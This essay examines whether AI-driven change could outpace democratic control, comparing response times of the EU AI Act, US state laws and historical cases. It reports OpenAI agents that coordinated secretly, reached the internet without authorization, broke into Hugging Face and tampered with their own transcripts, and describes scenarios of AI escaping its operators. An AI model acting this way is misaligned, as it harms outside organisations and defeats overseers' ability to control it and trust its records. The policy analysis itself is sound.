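# Whether AI-driven change could outrun democratic control of AI

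## What would it mean for AI to outrun political control?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can write, program, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. The few companies that build the most capable systems are known as frontier developers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week in February 2026. The number has grown since. Governments have begun to regulate AI. The European Union (EU) has its AI Act, and California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers. People disagree about whether governments can keep their authority over AI for decades, because AI may change faster than legislatures, courts and regulators can act.

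Political control of AI is the ability of accountable humans to find out what AI systems do, set binding limits on them, enforce those limits and reverse earlier decisions. People are accountable if voters, courts or a legislature can remove or overrule them. The four abilities can weaken separately. For example, a regulator may be able to fine a company but have no way to learn what the company's systems did last week. Finding out what AI systems do is already difficult when companies use them for AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that much of the data on this practice exists only inside those companies.

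*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in general as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a ministry can lose control of one product while parliament keeps the power to ban the whole class of products, and a company can have firm control of a technology that the public does not control at all.

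### Political control and technical control

Technical control is narrower than political control and concerns only whether a developer can make its own system follow instructions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses this technical sense when it describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

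Technical control can fail while political control holds. In 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that act on a computer by themselves) to work on hacking tests, isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but it was still subject to the courts, and governments had the same legal powers over it as before.

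Technical control can also be complete while political control is absent, as it would be if a company's systems obeyed it perfectly but no outside authority could inspect them or order a halt. Obedience may even make matters worse. Chan and colleagues warn that once AI performs key functions of a state, anyone who wants to seize power needs the cooperation of fewer people.

Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that design alone cannot make AI controllable. Someone has to do the controlling, and decades of experience with automation suggest that human overseers often fail to step in when it counts. They also distinguish democratic input from democratic control, since a company that invites the public's views still decides which questions to ask. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) similarly distinguishes alignment, which is about whether a system pursues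 the intended goals, from collective control, which is also about who takes part in which decisions and how much their views count.

Political control depends on technical control, though. If nobody can shut a system down, a court order to shut it down has no effect, so a bad enough technical failure also ends political control.

### From the first sign to an enforced rule

Response time is the time from the first public sign of a problem to an enforced rule that addresses it. It has five stages: notice, agree, enact, implement and enforce.

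A problem is first noticed when it becomes public, as the Hugging Face break-in did when OpenAI disclosed it in July 2026. Decision-makers then have to agree that the problem calls for a rule, and on what kind. *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes how the EU's institutions spent the last weeks of negotiation on the AI Act in late 2023 disputing whether to cover the most capable general models. Lawmakers next enact the rule, as California did in September 2025 with SB 53, a transparency act for frontier developers. Implementation turns general duties into instructions that a company can follow, which was the purpose of the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Enforcement begins when an authority can compel compliance. The European Commission could do so from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a commentary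 on the international report of the same name.

Whether AI has outrun political control has to be judged separately for each problem, and the existence of a law does not show that a problem is under control. Chan and colleagues looked at what companies must disclose about their internal use of AI for AI research. They judged that existing frameworks, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code, either cover this use inadequately or do not specify what companies should report. The response to that problem is therefore unfinished, even if many laws address related ones.

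A response can also stall at any stage because something other than time is lacking. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists what an authority needs in order to control a risk: technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A legislature can quickly grant legal authority without providing the other three. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, warn that this happens when a law requires audits but doesn't fund people who can evaluate them, so the paperwork only gives the appearance of oversight.

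### Three speeds, and the test of reversibility

Arguments about whether AI moves "too fast" often conflate the speeds of three things: capability, adoption and institutional response. Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could do AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and that they have since progressed to tasks that take hours or days. Adoption is the spread of AI into actual use, which is much more uneven. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put it above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The speed of institutional response is how quickly institutions move through the five stages above.

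The distinction matters because not every danger depends on how quickly people adopt AI. Mass unemployment would require wide adoption, but a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could do harm with only one user. An AI system that speeds up AI research needs no customers, since its developer can use it internally before anyone outside knows it exists.

A government can be slow to pass laws without losing control. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, recalls in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that some participants in discussions 15 years earlier insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote, the United States still had no law specific to it. That delay may have been negligent, but Congress could have passed such a law in any of those years, and a late law would have worked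 about as well as an early one.

Governments lose control when something they cannot reverse happens before they enforce a rule. Control therefore depends on whether their response time, *R*, is shorter than *T*, the time from the first public sign of a problem to the irreversible event. If *R* is four years and the problem stays correctable for ten, the government keeps control, though people may suffer in the meantime. It loses control if *R* is one year and the irreversible event comes in the sixth month. A government can therefore respond faster than it used to and still lose control, if *T* shrinks more than *R* does.

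Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, is a small-scale example of AI outrunning political control. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them. A government can later ban their use and punish violators, but it cannot retrieve every copy. Chan and colleagues describe a much worse case, in which AI systems escape their operators' computers and form persistent networks that are hard to contain.

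Most cases lie somewhere between reversible and irreversible. The British scholar David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology around 1980, treated reversibility as a matter of degree. According to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), he considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake and undo its costs quickly and cheaply. Laws can also be hard to correct. Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky" because firms build their business around a law and inertia keeps even a bad one in place. A hasty law could therefore weaken the ability to reverse earlier decisions, which is itself a part of political control.

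### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The claim that technology changes faster than the law governing it is called the pacing problem, and it predates the current generation of AI. The Bridge (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes, who said in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The EU's AI Act is a good example. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook, and legislators had to rework the law before they had passed it. Verfassungsblog describes two kinds of remedy, faster oversight and slower technology, as compatible.

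In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge described a problem beyond speed, which he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design and use, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but changing the car also meant changing the other technologies that had grown up around it.

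Even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would face this dilemma, because early on it would not know enough about the technology to regulate it well. Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed.

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict a technology's effects, so he recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling stress that he also recommended keeping a range of options, so that society does not come to depend on any single one. Croy points out that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that someone who cannot predict its effects at all cannot tell how much to spend on this. Croy answers that such total ignorance is rare, and gives the example of the electric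 car, whose effects were much easier to forecast in 1990 than the car's had been in 1908. AI's effects are probably not wholly unpredictable either, since researchers have described several of the possible harms in advance, though they disagree about how likely and how close these are.

### The objection from general law

Some legal scholars think the pacing problem rests on a mistake about what law is. Bennett Moses (2003) writes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, "All conduct, including conduct aided by technology, is subject to law." Killing someone with a newly invented device is murder, just as it is with bare hands. On this view, most new technology doesn't require new law, and the response time for many harms is close to zero because existing rules already cover them.

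Dickinson and Frazier apply the point to AI. If a company keeps publishing statements from its chatbot that it knows are false and damaging, it can be liable for defamation. If an autonomous machine injures someone, courts can ask the usual questions about defective design, missing warnings and negligent operators. Consumer protection law bans deceiving customers, which includes making false claims about AI products. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) goes further and argues that new technology should rarely lead to new law, because legislators cannot gather the knowledge they would need and the largest companies tend to shape the rules in their own favor.

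Bennett Moses is more cautious about where general law fails. Sometimes nobody can tell which rule applies. In 1955 an English court had to decide whether accepting a contract by telex was like accepting it by telephone or by post, and a good lawyer could have argued either side. Sometimes the reason for a rule disappears, as it did for the old doctrine that a landowner owns the air up to the heavens once people began flying over the land. And sometimes a rule stays sound but becomes too hard to enforce, as happened to copyright with digital copying.

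The objection defeats the crude version of the pacing problem, in which no existing law applies to new technology, but it is weaker against the test of reversibility. Liability mostly works after the harm, through courts that Dickinson and Frazier concede are sometimes slow, and it relies on a payment or court order still being able to put things right. That is a reasonable expectation for defamation or a car crash, but a doubtful one for a harm that ruins everyone, including the defendant.

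### Two opposed arguments

One side of the debate holds that governments will have time to respond. A change big enough to threaten political control would also threaten people who hold power now, such as rival parties, competing firms and other states, and they can be expected to obstruct it. Adoption also takes time. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) argues that technology cannot outpace society's ability to adapt, because that ability limits how fast people take up new technology. A system that performs well in a laboratory changes little until hospitals, banks and ministries have bought it and reorganized their work around it. They do this slowly and in public view, so regulators can notice each step and have a chance to intervene. In the terms used above, rivalry and slow adoption lengthen *T*, so that even a government with a long *R*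 can respond before the damage is permanent.

The other side holds that acceleration will remove this time. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues argue that if AI takes over the rest of the work of building its successors, it could set off an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances happen in months or less. The decisive steps would take place inside a few companies, before the slow process of adoption had begun. Rivalry might then push companies and states to go faster, and rivals can check one another only while none can vastly outthink the others. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance, since it may be too late to act once the explosion begins.

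## How quickly do democracies respond to a new technology?

A government keeps control if its response time, *R*, is shorter than the time until something irreversible happens. The EU's AI Act gives the best measurement of *R* for AI, because its rules for general-purpose models have now gone from proposal to enforcement powers. The US record is messier and consists mostly of state laws, unfinished bills and voluntary pledges. Older cases are also useful because they show that Congress has occasionally passed enormous laws in under a month.

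### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It had published a white paper on AI in February 2020, so counting from the proposal makes the EU's response look a little faster than it was.

The proposal put most of its duties on high-risk systems. The maker of a system for screening job applicants, for example, would have to manage its risks, meet standards for data quality and assess it before selling it. The proposal had no provisions for general-purpose AI, but the member states' governments had already begun drafting some when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. They agreed on a common position within a week. The European Parliament went further and included duties for the underlying models in its own version, which it adopted in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, 12 months after ChatGPT's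 release.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal, but none of its duties applied on that day. The act set four later dates for parts of it to begin applying, from February 2025 to August 2027. The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for another year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes that year as an adjustment period and lists the powers that the Commission's AI Office gained when it ended on 2 August 2026. The office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix a problem and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

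The EU took 39 months to make its AI Act law, 51 to bring its duties on AI models into effect and 63 to make those duties enforceable. Legislators chose the last 24 months as waiting periods because companies needed instructions and the AI Office needed staff. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. South Korea also chose to wait. It passed a general AI law in December 2024, applied it from January 2026 and then held off on fines for at least another year.

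The EU's proposal did not cover general-purpose models, so the response time for them is better counted from the first public sign of the problem. If that was the release of ChatGPT, the EU took 20 months to bring a law into force and 44 to gain the power to enforce it.

### Which dates moved

The EU kept the dates for general-purpose models but postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems a few days before they were due to start. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, moved these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. If the EU keeps to these dates, the two sets of duties will start 79 and 87 months after the original proposal.

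The amending law gives two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to check compliance. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline had been August 2025.

The European Commission proposed the delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text on 16 June 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a dispute about which products to cover held up a deal expected in late April, and that the approaching August date put pressure on everyone to finish. The law entered into force on 27 July, eight months after the proposal and six days before the postponed duties would have begun. So the EU's three lawmaking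 institutions can act in eight months when a fixed date is about to impose costs on companies, although agreeing to postpone a duty is probably easier than agreeing to create one.

The same law bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse, from 2 December 2026. The EU took 11 months to respond if the count starts in January 2026, when the chatbot Grok caused an outcry by producing sexualized images of real women at users' request. But an app called DeepNude was already producing fake nudes from photographs of women in June 2019, and counting from then gives 89 months. Most measurements of response time have this weakness, because the start date, unlike the legally recorded end date, depends on when someone thinks the problem became visible.

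### A first test of the new powers

The EU's powers to enforce its AI Act took effect just after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

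By October the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations as early as that month.

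So even with the law already in place, it took about five months to get from a public incident to being close to a formal investigation. A decision would take longer. The closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission opened its first formal case under that act in December 2023, against the social network X, and fined the company in December 2025. A case against an AI developer that started now and moved at the same speed would produce a fine around the end of 2028. That is much better than starting again with a new law, but slow if the problem recurs every few months.

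### The United States: state laws and federal drafts

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their cost and size rather than the risk of their use. He also asked a group of experts for advice. In January 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which follows the group's emphasis on transparency and is considerably milder. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

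California therefore took 23 months to get from the first bill to a law in effect. Counting only from SB 53's introduction gives 12 months but leaves out the failed attempt, which was part of the same response.

Legislators introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after its introduction. California and New York both moved much faster than the EU, but their laws are far narrower than the AI Act, and neither state had to get 27 governments to agree.

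As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed any law on frontier developers. The news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes three major proposals that would each create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it in early December 2026, they would not have applied until June 2028. The office of the Republican representative Jay Obernolte has published another draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

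These bills will also lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not do so quickly. In *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, Nix (2026) found little agreement among them on what to do.

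Congress can legislate on AI, as the Take It Down Act shows. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Its sponsors introduced it in June 2024, and President Trump signed it in May 2025 after the House had approved it by 409 votes to 2. Platforms had to comply from May 2026. Even this narrow bill, about a harm that almost nobody defends, took 11 months to become law and 23 months to place an enforceable duty on platforms.

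### Faster routes

Presidents can act without Congress. In October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and security, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents mainly as cyber defense. Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the new order but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled", according to Newsday. Executive orders can be made and undone quickly, which helps if one was a mistake but means that companies can't count on them lasting.

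On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The text had no deadlines, and the administration and the companies did not agree on any until 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

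The White House says one purpose of the controls is "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies signed the accord only about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which fits that description rather well. But the pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If response time is measured up to an enforced rule, the response is not yet complete. The accord could still shorten a later response, for example if Congress made the same commitments binding once the companies had auditors in place.

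The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to answer questions. Congress last broadened its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices in 1938. The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The compulsory questions came about three months after the Hugging Face disclosure, far sooner than any new law could have. A penalty, if there is one, may take much longer. The FTC took 16 months to investigate Facebook and reach a settlement over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy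 had obtained the data of millions of users.

The fastest response may have been a private one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI systems had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet, and the companies had told the government before the public. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency (summarized by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

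Officials were therefore responding before there was any public sign of a problem, and response time as defined here was close to zero. However, they issued a request, and the public learned of it only through a newspaper, so voters and most of their representatives had no chance to judge whether it went too far or not far enough. Secrecy may well have been justified, since publishing the details would have helped attackers. But it still weakens accountability, and a government that relied on secret requests for everything could respond quickly without being under democratic control.

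### Three earlier cases

The world learned of nuclear weapons on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act almost a year later, on 1 August 1946, after Congress had spent much of that time arguing about whether soldiers or civilians should run the nuclear program. The act gave a civilian commission a monopoly on fissile material, and the commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947. The delay did little harm, because the army kept control in the meantime.

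International control took far longer. The United States proposed it at the United Nations in June 1946, but the plan failed within months because the Soviet Union would not accept it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested weapons, and none of the four has given them up. In these cases *T* was shorter than *R*. The treaty was still worth having because it probably helped keep the number of nuclear states low.

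The bank rescue of 2008 was among the fastest major laws in modern US history. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and President Bush signed a $700 billion rescue 18 days later, on 3 October. The Treasury put money into the first banks on 28 October. But signs of trouble had appeared in the summer of 2007, well over a year before the rescue. The rescue did nothing to stop banks from taking the same risks again, so Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's collapse. The act's Volcker rule restricts banks from speculating with their own money. Banks had to comply with it from July 2015, almost seven years after Lehman's collapse.

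In 2020 Congress was nearly as quick. US authorities announced the country's first confirmed case of COVID-19 on 21 January, and President Trump signed a relief law of about $2 trillion, the CARES Act, on 27 March. The Senate had passed it 96 to 0. Payments began to reach people's bank accounts in mid-April.

### The cases side by side

The table gives elapsed time to the nearest month. "Decision" means a law, a pledge or an official demand. For laws that mainly spend money, the last column shows when the first money went out.

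| Case | Clock starts | Months to decision | Months to enforcement or first effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | 39 | 63 |
| The same rules | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 20 | 44 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | 39 | 79 and 87 (scheduled) |
| EU law postponing high-risk duties | Proposal, November 2025 | 8 | 8 |
| California, SB 1047 and then SB 53 | First bill, February 2024 | 20 | 23 |
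| New York, RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | 9 | 22 (scheduled) |
| US Take It Down Act | Bill, June 2024 | 11 | 23 |
| US federal law on frontier developers | ChatGPT, November 2022 | None after 48 | None |
| White House accord | OpenAI disclosure, July 2026 | 2 | None (voluntary) |
| FTC investigation | OpenAI disclosure, July 2026 | 3 (subpoenas confirmed) | None yet |
| NSA request on cryptography | Public disclosure, December 2026 | About 0 | None (a request) |
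| Atomic Energy Act | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 12 | 17 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 275 | 295 |
| US bank rescue | Lehman bankruptcy, September 2008 | Under 1 | 1 |
| Dodd–Frank Act and Volcker rule | Lehman bankruptcy, September 2008 | 22 | 82 |
| US pandemic relief | First US case, January 2020 | 2 | 3 |

The starting points differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Counting from a bill leaves out the time spent writing it, which makes the state laws look faster relative to responses counted from ChatGPT's release.

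### What the fast responses had in common

Visible harm seems to matter most to how quickly legislators act. On 29 September 2008 the US House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue. The stock market fell about 7% that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later. The revision included tax breaks to win votes, but those alone seem unlikely to have changed so many minds so quickly. AI has caused some visible harm, and legislators have reacted to it, for example by banning sexual deepfakes. But an acceleration of AI research inside a company might not hurt anyone until very late, so legislators would have to act on forecasts, which they seldom do quickly.

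Governments also respond faster when fewer people have to agree. The Atomic Energy Act took 12 months because one country could pass it by itself, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which dealt with the same technology, took 275 because rival countries had to cooperate. China, which is not a democracy, published binding rules for generative AI in July 2023 and applied them from 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Democracies deliberately give more people a say, and rivals among them often block one another.

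Officials who move fast usually have a plan ready. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, Treasury staff wrote a memo on how to rescue the banks. The pandemic law used existing unemployment offices and tax records to send out money. New York had California's example to borrow from. By contrast, standards bodies for the EU's high-risk rules had to work out from scratch what a compliant AI system looks like, and they missed their deadline.

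An agency can act under existing law without waiting for the legislature, as the FTC did, but courts may decide that the law doesn't give it that power. In November 2021, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used emergency powers from a 1970 law to require large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. The Supreme Court blocked the rule about two months later. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing could end similarly.

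The rescue and relief laws also handed out money, so the companies affected mostly wanted them. A law limiting AI would lack that advantage. The Atomic Energy Act regulated an activity that the government already owned. Dodd–Frank is probably the better guide to what happens when a legislature restricts a rich industry that objects. The table shows 22 months to a law and 82 months to compliance with one of its main rules.

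Acting quickly also had costs. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraudsters had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion from pandemic unemployment programs. Those losses may have been acceptable for the sake of getting money out in weeks, but a badly designed limit on AI could be harder to defend.

### Beyond the famous cases

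These cases are not a representative sample. People remember the bank rescue because it was fast, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it came late. The selection also leaves out most failures. Fewer than 2 in 100 bills become law in a typical recent Congress, and an average response time based only on enacted laws ignores problems that still have no law. To get a fair estimate, a researcher would first list problems without knowing how they turned out, then count each unanswered one as taking at least the time elapsed so far.

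Systematic figures exist for some parts of the process. European Parliament statistics for 2014 to 2019 show that laws agreed at first reading, the usual route, took roughly a year and a half on average. The AI Act, also agreed at first reading, took about twice as long. In 2009 the GAO examined 16 US regulations from several agencies and found that they had taken about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly 14. The GAO chose the 16 as case studies, so the average is only a rough indication. In 2012 it found that the safety and health standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. OSHA has a reputation for being slow, and courts demand unusually strong evidence from it.

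Each of these figures covers a single stage, but a new kind of regulation often needs a statute and then agency rules. If Congress passed a law on frontier developers 22 months after a crisis, as it did with Dodd–Frank, and an agency then took the GAO's average of four years to write the rules, the whole process would take 70 months. The EU needed 63 months for its rules on general-purpose models.

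## Does political rivalry slow change?

Four years after ChatGPT came out, Congress still had passed no law on frontier developers. Some people find such slowness reassuring, because politicians who cannot agree on how to regulate AI may also be unable to agree on handing power over to it. In that case, rivalry would slow the changes that governments most need time to deal with.

### The argument in four steps

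No author seems to have set out the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Parties, branches of government, companies and countries share power, and they are rivals.
2. Handing authority to AI systems would help some of them and hurt others.
3. Those who expect to lose can block the change or delay it.
4. The transfer of authority will therefore take decades, and people will stay in charge in the meantime.

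Authority here means the power to decide. A benefits office gives up some of its authority if it lets an AI system decide who receives a benefit and no official checks the decision, but not if it only uses a chatbot to draft its letters.

The third step has the clearest defenders. In *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, recalls an engineer who suggested that advanced AI could bring clean water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replied that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionized workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and shop owners don't want anyone digging up the street. In some cities, armed gangs resell water at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, he writes, but "it will have no way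 of overcoming them".

In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Anton Leicht gives the example of US ports. For two months in 2024 it looked as if they might automate, but the dockworkers' union stopped it, even though rival countries already had automated ports. Leicht expects AI to create many more such opponents. They will probably be harder to overcome, because current systems threaten programmers, analysts and other white-collar workers, who are richer than dockworkers and live all over the country. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, adds that most powerful people have an interest in stopping their rivals from using AI to concentrate power.

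None of the three writers takes the fourth step. Fukuyama's essay is about why AI may not produce explosive economic growth, and in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation* he warns that people will delegate too much authority to machines. Leicht fears a chaotic backlash. Hadshar mainly worries that a small group will seize power despite its rivals. All three accept that people who lose from a change can obstruct it, but it takes a further argument to show that they will obstruct the right changes for long enough.

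### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the standard theory of political blocking in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). In this theory, a veto player is a person or body that has to agree before a policy can change. Some veto players are created by constitutions, such as the US president, the House and the Senate. Others are parties in a governing coalition, which can bring the government down if it ignores them. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis counts several in the United States and Italy but only one in Britain and Greece, where a single party usually governed at the time. In the EU, two or three bodies have to agree to legislation.

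If five bodies can each veto a change, and each approves it with probability 0.8 independently of the others, the change passes with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten bodies, the probability is about 11%. If five bodies consider a new proposal every year at the same odds, the average wait for one to pass is about three years. An average wait of nearly 30 years would require 15 such bodies. Ordinary vetoes therefore explain delays of a few years more easily than the decades in the fourth step.

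This result depends heavily on the assumption that the five bodies decide independently. If the same events move all of them, so that they always vote alike, the probability goes back up to 80%. If one of them is firmly opposed, the probability drops to zero, and trying again next year doesn't help.

Tsebelis asks which policies every veto player would prefer to the existing one, and calls this set the winset of the status quo. Suppose a scale measures how strict AI rules are, with today's rules at 0, and three parties must all agree to any change. Their ideal rules are at 2, 3 and 10, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The party at 2 would accept anything between 0 and 4, the party at 3 anything up to 6, and the party at 10 anything up to 20, so all three would accept any rules between 0 and 4. A fourth party at 2.5 would make no difference, because it would accept anything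 the others can agree on. But if the fourth party wants weaker rules than today's, the winset is empty and the rules stay as they are. Disagreement among veto players can therefore matter more than their number. Tsebelis adds that large changes become harder when each collective veto player is internally united.

Vetoes protect the status quo, whatever it is. In most democracies, companies may develop and use AI unless a law restricts this, so the people who need the veto players' consent are those who want to restrict AI. The rivalry argument depends on the assumption that rivalry lengthens *T*, the time until something irreversible happens. Veto player theory gives a firmer reason to think that rivalry lengthens *R*, the time government takes to respond.

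The theory supports the rivalry argument better where existing law reserves a decision for people. A country whose constitution leaves verdicts to human judges would have to amend it before an AI system could give them, and opponents would have ample opportunity to block the amendment. But if a judge signs whatever verdict the software drafts, the judge loses influence without an amendment or any other political decision that a rival could veto.

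Tsebelis also expects bureaucrats and judges to become more independent where there are many veto players, because legislators cannot easily overrule them with a new law. This may help political control, for example when a regulator stretches an old statute to cover AI companies. It may also weaken control, if an agency starts relying on AI in ways the legislature dislikes but cannot agree to forbid. If a presidential system cannot solve its problems, Tsebelis thinks a military regime may replace it, which would leave people in charge but no longer accountable.

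*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual view among political scientists, that more veto players make a country better at keeping its commitments but worse at adapting to shocks. Tsebelis doesn't take a side on whether that is good. He expects people to value stable policy when they like the status quo, and quick decisions when they don't or when an outside shock disturbs something they want to keep. Someone who worries about rapid AI progress fits the last case. They may want a legislature that can act fast because they like human government as it is and want to keep it.

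### Waiting for the other side to pay

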